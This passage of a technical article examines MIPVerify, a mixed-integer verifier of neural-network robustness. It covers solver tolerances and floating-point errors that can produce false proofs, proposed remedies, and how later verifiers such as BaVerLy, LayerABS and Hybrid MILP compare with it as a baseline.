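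Small violations can also add up. JuMP's documentation describes a program with 8,192 variables that SCS, a solver for continuous problems, reported as solved. No constraint was violated by more than about 0.00005, but the computed minimum was 0.00003 instead of 0.8479. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ corrected the result. Gurobi and HiGHS have tighter default tolerances than SCS, but a MIPVerify program can also have thousands of constraints.

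All of these violations make the program more permissive, so on their own they would lead to false counterexamples, not false proofs. A false proof can arise when rounding makes the solver discard part of the search that contains a real adversarial example. Gurobi gives an example of a solver losing solutions this way on a linear program with 975 constraints. Rescaling the variables doesn't change the problem mathematically, and the solver found the same optimum until the scaling factors reached 10⁸. It then reported the problem as infeasible or unbounded, the status MIPVerify users see when a network is robust.

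The coefficients in that failed run covered about 28 orders of magnitude. Those in the MIPVerify tutorial cover nearly eight, a little more than the six that Gurobi recommends.

A query is also unreliable when its limit is very close to the true minimum distortion. The closest 9 in the tutorial is at distance 0.0460847. If a user limits changes to 0.046084, the exact program has no solution, but a solver may still accept an image that exceeds the limit by less than 10⁻⁶. JuMP warns that two solvers, or one solver with different settings, can disagree about such programs without either having a bug.

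Gurobi recommends rerunning these cases with a feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁹. In MIPVerify, the main solve and bound tightening take separate solver options, so users have to change the tolerance in both. Stricter tolerances reduce the errors from binary variables but don't remove them, and they can make solving much slower.

### The package's own checks

MIPVerify checks bounds while it computes them. According to MIPVerify's *Core Operations*, the package already has a bound from interval arithmetic when it calls the solver, and what it does next depends on the outcome:

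- If the solver reports an optimum, the package uses that value, but it raises an error if the value is worse than the interval bound.
- If the solver runs out of time, the package compares the best bound proved so far with the interval bound and keeps the better one.
- If anything else happens, the package prints a warning and keeps the interval bound.

This check catches solver bounds that are looser than those from interval arithmetic, but not bounds that are too tight, which can lead to a false proof. Suppose interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 on a ReLU's input, and the true maximum is 0.5. If the solver returned 2.1, the package would raise an error. If it returned 0.4, the package would accept this as an improvement. The MILP would then leave out every image that gives the ReLU an input above 0.4, including any adversarial ones.

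The default tightening method, `mip`, seems to allow bounds that are slightly too narrow even without rounding. In the tutorial logs, Gurobi accepts a solution as optimal when its value is within 0.01% of the best proved bound. According to the documentation, MIPVerify then uses that solution's value instead of the proved bound. If the solver finds a maximum of 0.5, the true maximum could be as high as 0.50005. The `lp` method avoids this because linear programs don't have this gap between the solution and the proved bound.

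Requiring a margin between labels makes counterexamples more likely to survive rounding but doesn't make proofs safer. The objective `worst` is more useful for proofs because it shows how close the rival label comes to winning. A user can compare the remaining lead with the rounding error expected on the deployed machine, and be suspicious of a proof that depends on a tiny lead.

### Checking counterexamples and proofs

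A counterexample is a single image, so it is easy to check. The user measures the largest pixel change and runs the deployed network on the image. If the change is within the limit and the label is wrong, the counterexample is real, whatever errors the solver made while finding it.

MIPVerify's *Interpreting the output of find_adversarial_example*, written for an older version of the package, makes this check on the closest 9. In the solver's output, the 7 scores higher than the 9 by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. When the tutorial runs the network on the same image, the 9 scores higher by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. In the *Quickstart*, the 7 scored higher for the same query, so rounding decided the label. The tutorial guarantees the target label only "within a small numeric tolerance". It also tests whether the perturbed image equals the original plus the perturbation, and Julia returns `false`, probably because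 some pixels differ in their last digits.

A proof has to cover the whole perturbation family. Even if each pixel could take only 256 gray levels, a limit of 0.03 would allow at least eight values for each of the 784 pixels, which makes more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible images. Nobody can run the network on all of them, so the user has to rely on the solver's search.

That search is hard to check. A linear program's solution comes with dual values, a second set of numbers that anyone can use to confirm that the solution is optimal to within the tolerances. For mixed-integer programs, Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says there is no simple check, and that Gurobi can't provide a mathematical proof that its answer is optimal. One of the tutorial's searches for the closest 9 involved 2,020 subproblems. An independent check would have to confirm the result for each one, and that the subproblems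 together cover every case, but MIPVerify gives the user only the final status and the model.

Attacking the deployed network can expose a false proof. Running the query with a second solver also helps, although both solvers could be wrong.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can cause MIPVerify to declare a network robust on an image when the running network has an adversarial example within the limit. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that rounding can make the robustness MIPVerify computes radically different from a network's actual robustness. Szász and colleagues showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that, for MIPVerify and the other verifiers they tested, proofs about the real-valued network need not hold for the deployed one.

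All three groups deliberately looked for failures, so their results don't show how often false proofs occur on ordinary networks. Someone who verifies a network from an untrusted source has more reason to worry than someone who verifies a network they trained themselves.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to verify slightly more than necessary, for example by proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the verifier's error may be much larger than this margin. They cite an earlier report that MIPVerify returned NaN ("not a number") for networks with some weights removed. Zombori and colleagues propose adding a very small perturbation to the weights, but only as a defense against their own attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible.

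Conservative rounding lets a verifier guarantee its results despite rounding error. When a calculation falls between two representable numbers, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the true value. Both the solver and the code that builds the MILP have to do this. It takes extra computation and leaves a query undecided when the correct label's lead is smaller than the accumulated rounding allowance. When Jia and Rinard wrote their paper, conservative solvers existed but were slow, and nobody had used them to verify neural networks.

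An exact solver that works with fractions would avoid rounding. Jia and Rinard doubt that this would be fast enough, and the code that computes the bounds would have to be exact too. Even then, the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supported it.

To cover the deployed network, a conservative verifier must also allow for that network's own rounding errors. By a standard worst-case estimate, the single-precision error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 784 products whose absolute values add up to 10, this bound is about 0.0005. The actual error is usually much smaller, so a verifier that allows for the worst case may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

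The estimate also doesn't cover every implementation. Winograd convolution, a faster method, performs different operations, and some hardware uses formats with fewer digits than single precision. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying exactly which implementations a sound verifier's proofs cover.

A verifier could instead model every rounding step of the deployed computation. Some logic-based solvers can do this in principle, but Jia and Rinard note that neural-network verifiers built on them use approximate arithmetic because it is faster. An exact model would also apply to only one way of running the network. If a new library version or processor added the numbers in a different order, the user would have to verify the network again.

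Fixed-point arithmetic changes the network rather than the verifier. Suppose all weights and unit outputs are multiples of 1/256, and biases are rounded to multiples of 1/65,536. Each product of a weight and an output is then a multiple of 1/65,536, and so is each sum of these products and a bias. If a machine computes the sum with an error of less than half of 1/65,536, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact sum. All machines that meet this condition compute the same scores, and the verifier can reproduce them.

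The restriction can make the network less accurate, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for real-valued ones. MIPVerify has no layer that rounds values. A user could write one with a whole-number variable for each rounded value, but these variables make the program slow to solve, and the layer would add many more of them.

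## MIPVerify as a baseline in later research

Researchers who build a new verifier often compare it with MIPVerify on speed and on the share of inputs it can settle. MIPVerify became a reference point through results that Tjeng and colleagues published in 2019. They compared how long MIPVerify and Reluplex, then the leading complete verifier, took to find minimum adversarial distortions for small MNIST networks. Reluplex uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. For l∞ distances, MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so the hardware may have differed, but a hardware difference alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

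In the same experiment, the largest l∞ distance that any incomplete verifier could prove safe was, on average, less than half the true minimum distortion.

The other well-known result was the first exact adversarial error for an MNIST classifier at l∞ distance 0.1, which was 4.38% for the 4,804-ReLU network. Earlier methods had narrowed that error to a range of less than two percentage points, but the range was much wider for larger perturbations. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, earlier methods put the error between 39.22% and 62.49%, and MIPVerify computed it as 48.98%.

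MIPVerify did not outperform earlier verifiers in every case. On the slow 500-ReLU network, it only narrowed the range from 11.51–34.77% to 14.36–30.81%, and it ran out of time on 372 images that an earlier incomplete verifier had proved robust. But its code was public, unlike that of the four other MILP verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discussed. This probably helped make MIPVerify the usual choice for comparisons.

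### What papers mean by "MIPVerify"

The name "MIPVerify" can refer to Tjeng's package, to its encoding used inside another tool, or to a separate reimplementation. These can differ greatly in speed, so a timing for one is weak evidence of how fast the others are.

*No Soundness in the Real World* used MIPVerify with Gurobi for its tests of rounding. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) used a slightly modified copy that checked one target label at a time. That paper concluded that MIPVerify does not scale to larger networks because it solves linear programs for individual neurons.

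Liao and colleagues reuse only the encoding. Their verifier, written in Python, applies the same four inequalities to a small selection of ReLUs and relaxes the rest.

NeuralVerification.jl, the Julia library that accompanies the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reimplements MIPVerify. The reimplementation omits the choice of norms and the maximum function, which MIPVerify needs for max-pooling. *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari et al., 2024) describes the older library as teaching code with suboptimal performance, so a slow result from that library is weak evidence about Tjeng's original package.

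ModelVerification.jl is a faster toolbox from some of the same research community, but its 2024 list of solvers did not include MIPVerify. Wei and colleagues tested ModelVerification.jl on one safety property of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It averaged 3.34 seconds per network, compared with 8.37 seconds for α,β-CROWN, whose times they took from competition results.

Reimplementations can also build on earlier ones. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), which studies control systems containing neural networks, uses a "local implementation of MIPVerify" that combines methods from NeuralVerification.jl and another Julia library.

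### Verifying similar images together

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) extended MIPVerify in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. MIPVerify verifies the images in a test set one at a time, even when the network processes many of them in nearly the same way. Their verifier, BaVerLy, handles similar images in batches.

BaVerLy first runs every image through the network and records which ReLUs are active. If a ReLU is active for one image and inactive for another, it must be unstable in any program that covers both. BaVerLy therefore groups images that have the same label and differ in as few ReLUs as possible.

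For each image in a batch, it computes bounds on the outputs of one intermediate layer. A single MILP then covers the remaining layers for the whole batch. Each image j has a binary variable Iⱼ, and exactly one of these equals 1. Every output y of the intermediate layer must satisfy two constraints for each image:

- y ≥ lⱼ·Iⱼ
- y ≤ uⱼ·Iⱼ + U(1 − Iⱼ)

Here lⱼ and uⱼ are the bounds on y for image j, and U is the largest upper bound in the batch. For the selected image, the constraints become lⱼ ≤ y ≤ uⱼ. For the others, they only require 0 ≤ y ≤ U, which is true anyway because ReLU outputs are never negative.

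Suppose the bounds are 0.2 to 0.5 for one image and 1.0 to 1.4 for another. A single interval covering both would also contain values such as 0.8, which neither image's bounds allow and which the binary variables exclude.

If the program has no solution, every image in the batch is robust. If it has one, the variable equal to 1 identifies the image that may be vulnerable. The counterexample could be false because bounds have replaced the early layers. BaVerLy therefore runs MIPVerify on that image alone, reusing the bounds it already has. It then sets the image's variable to 0 and continues with the rest of the batch. A learning algorithm chooses the batch sizes, favoring those at which BaVerLy has proved the most images robust per second.

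Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared the two tools on 20 sets of 100 images, with one label per set. BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average, and between 1.4 and 4.1 times as fast on individual sets. The largest speed-up was on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units, where the total time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75. When the sets had mixed labels, BaVerLy had fewer similar images to group and was between 1.4 and 2.6 times as fast.

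The comparison is fairly well controlled, since both tools used Gurobi 12.0.1 with eight threads and the same settings. Under those settings, Gurobi stopped at the first adversarial example, so the times are for deciding robustness, not for finding minimum distortions. The paper describes computing bounds with integer programs, which suggests that MIPVerify ran with its default setting, `mip`. In the MIPVerify tutorial, `mip` was much slower than `lp`, so BaVerLy's advantage might be different if both tools used `lp`.

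BaVerLy ran 2.5 times as fast when it learned the batch size as when it chose the size at random. But that test used a much smaller perturbation (ε = 0.00001) than the main MNIST comparisons (0.03 to 0.1).

### Using fewer binary variables

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) call MIPVerify the most advanced MILP verification algorithm, but point out that it needs one binary variable for every unstable ReLU. Their sign-absolute reformulation theory (SART) removes some of these variables.

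SART rewrites ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2 and uses the fact that some absolute values need no binary variable. If a ReLU's output y has a positive weight in a sum being minimized, the constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 are sufficient, because minimization pushes y down to the larger of x and 0. If the weight is negative, minimization pushes y up, so the binary variable is needed to keep y at its true value.

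In the worked example with inputs from 0 to 1, h1 and h3 are unstable and the gap between the labels is h2 − h1 − h3. Minimizing the gap requires binary variables for both h1 and h3 because they have negative weights, but maximizing it requires neither. SART halves the number of binary variables in the last hidden layer across the lower-bound and upper-bound programs combined. Xu and colleagues prove that earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP, because their ReLU outputs appear in constraints instead of the objective.

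Their complete verifier, LayerABS, applies the idea repeatedly, treating each layer in turn as the last one while it computes bounds. It starts with DeepPoly, a fast incomplete method that uses no binary variables. If DeepPoly fails, LayerABS encodes the last two layers exactly, and if that also fails, it encodes the whole network.

Xu and colleagues tested it on six fully connected MNIST networks, using 100 correctly classified images per network and ε between 0.015 and 0.019. They used Gurobi 11 and 28 threads, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The table gives the number of images each verifier left undecided, with the mean time per image in brackets. β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound algorithm inside α,β-CROWN, ran on a graphics processor.

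| Layers × units | MIPVerify | LayerABS | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 20 (600 s) | 13 (396 s) | 53 (1,047 s) |
| 5 × 80 | 30 (807 s) | 17 (449 s) | 51 (1,046 s) |
| 6 × 100 | 34 (925 s) | 17 (440 s) | 49 (990 s) |
| 9 × 100 | 33 (964 s) | 16 (459 s) | 55 (1,111 s) |
| 10 × 80 | 23 (675 s) | 10 (282 s) | 42 (845 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 47 (1,199 s) | 25 (777 s) | 41 (830 s) |

Compared with MIPVerify, LayerABS cut the timeout rate by up to 22 percentage points and the mean time by up to 58.3%. Xu and colleagues also ran LayerABS with a standard MILP encoding in place of its new one, SART. This left 26 images undecided on the largest network, only one more than with SART. Across the six networks, SART reduced the mean time by 2.8% to 8.6%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from DeepPoly and the staged approach.

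It is also unclear what code was run as MIPVerify. The experimental setup lists Python 3.9 and Gurobi 11, but not Julia or a MIPVerify version. The paper also credits Tjeng and colleagues with a ReLU formula that uses one symmetric bound, M = max(|l|, |u|), whereas the original uses l and u separately.

The symmetric version is looser. For h1 in the worked example, with l = −0.3 and u = 0.5, M is 0.5. When the network's input is 0.3, this ReLU's input is 2(0.3) − 0.9 = −0.3, so h1 should be zero. The separate bounds force it to zero even in the relaxed program, but the symmetric bound lets it reach 0.1. Symmetric bounds greatly slowed verification in the 2019 ablation, although part of that slowdown came from treating every ReLU as unstable, which Xu and colleagues don't do. If their baseline used this formula, it may have been slower than Tjeng's package, but the published results don't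 settle the question.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

MIPVerify left fewer images undecided than β-CROWN on five of the six networks, which is surprising given how well α,β-CROWN does in competitions. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to β-CROWN. On the smallest network, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 11 images, while the results list none for β-CROWN. The full α,β-CROWN tool also searches for adversarial examples, so it would probably have settled some of these images.

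A MILP solver solves a linear program for each subproblem, which gives tight bounds but takes a long time on a large network. α,β-CROWN computes looser bounds by passing linear functions through the layers, and a graphics processor can do this for many subproblems at once. α,β-CROWN works well if the search needs few branches or the looser bounds are good enough to end most branches early.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* introduces BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN that reuses what the search has already proved. In the worked example, no adversarial example exists when h1 and h3 are both off. Any adversarial example must therefore have at least one of them on, so BICCOS can add the constraint a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 to every other subproblem. It then checks whether a shorter condition is enough. Turning off h1 alone rules out an adversarial example,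 so the constraint becomes a₁ = 1.

The BICCOS experiments include Venus2, a newer MILP-based verifier, instead of MIPVerify. The next table gives the share of images that each tool proved robust within 200 seconds, with mean times in brackets. The last column gives an upper bound, which is the share of images for which attacks found no adversarial example.

| Convolutional network | Venus2 | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
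|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% (148 s) | 71.0% (3.5 s) | 75.5% (13.4 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 47.5% (26 s) | 45.5% (5.2 s) | 49.0% (4.3 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 33.5% (72 s) | 42.5% (4.8 s) | 48.5% (10.3 s) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | no result | 47.5% (6.4 s) | 54.5% (17.8 s) | 65.0% |

Venus2 proved slightly more images robust than β-CROWN on one network but far fewer on two others, and it was always slower. The difficulty grows with network size. An earlier extension, GCP-CROWN, takes extra constraints from a MILP solver and applies them on the graphics processor. On one set of small networks, this raised the number of verified cases from 20 to 25. On CIFAR-100 networks with millions of parameters, 119 cases were verified with or without the extra constraints, while BICCOS verified 125.

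A pure MILP also struggles with some other perturbation families. *FocusBranch* (2026) considers attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. When three to six pixels could change, Gurobi verified none of the convolutional cases. The MILP runs were still useful as a check, because they and several other tools found adversarial examples for inputs that the library auto_LiRPA had reported as verified.

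### Where MILP still helps

According to Liao and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) four times in a row up to 2024, when it finished ahead of PyRAT, Marabou and NNenum. They note that the competition has favored fairly easy cases, which a good verifier can solve in tens of seconds. Its ranking is therefore a poor guide to how verifiers perform on networks that were not trained to be easy to verify.

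Giving α,β-CROWN more time helps little on such networks. For the MNIST network with five layers of 100 units, raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of verified images only from 33% to 40%. The full MILP encoding also verified 40%, but took a mean of 6,100 seconds per image, compared with 1,026 for α,β-CROWN.

Liao and colleagues' Hybrid MILP combines the two approaches. It runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses Gurobi on the images that remain undecided. This second stage works through the network layer by layer, solving many small programs to tighten the bounds on each neuron. Each program has binary variables for at most a few dozen ReLUs, whereas one large program would have a binary variable for every unstable ReLU.

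Hybrid MILP chooses these ReLUs by first solving the fully relaxed program. It then uses the values in that solution to estimate how much the bound could improve if each ReLU were exact. An earlier method, which used only weights and the width of each ReLU's bounds, needed about six times as many binary variables for the same accuracy.

The results below are the shares of images left undecided, again with mean times.

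| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) |

The gains are largest on small fully connected networks, where MIPVerify also did better than β-CROWN in Xu and colleagues' tests. On the residual network, Gurobi had nothing left to solve.

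Better bounds can also make a single large MILP competitive on individual cases. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) reports solving, within five minutes, one case that no complete verifier from the competition had settled. But when time was short, faster bounding methods verified more cases.

### What a fair comparison must state

Two results for MNIST networks with six layers of 100 units show that published figures are hard to compare. In Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's tests, MIPVerify settled all 100 images at ε = 0.03. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it left 34 of 100 undecided at ε = 0.019, even though a smaller perturbation should make verification easier. The tests differed in network weights, solver version, number of threads and time limit. Any of these could have contributed, as could a difference in the code itself.

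A paper that uses MIPVerify as a baseline should therefore report:

- The package version, or a clear statement that the baseline is a reimplementation. If the code is new, readers also need to know whether it uses separate lower and upper bounds.
- The solver, its version and its settings. Published tests range from Gurobi 7.5.2 in 2019 to 12.0.1 in 2025. Stopping at the first adversarial example is also a much easier task than finding the closest one.
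- The tightening setting, since the package's default differs from the one in the 2019 experiments.
- The hardware, including the number of processor threads. For comparisons with α,β-CROWN, this includes the graphics processor, which MIPVerify does not use.
- The time limit and how averages treat timeouts. On Xu and colleagues' largest network, MIPVerify's mean was 1,199 seconds, of which about 940 came from the 47 images that reached the limit. A longer limit would have raised that mean even if the verifier had settled more images.
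- How the network was trained, and for which ε. In Tjeng and colleagues' tests, training alone changed verification time nearly fortyfold.
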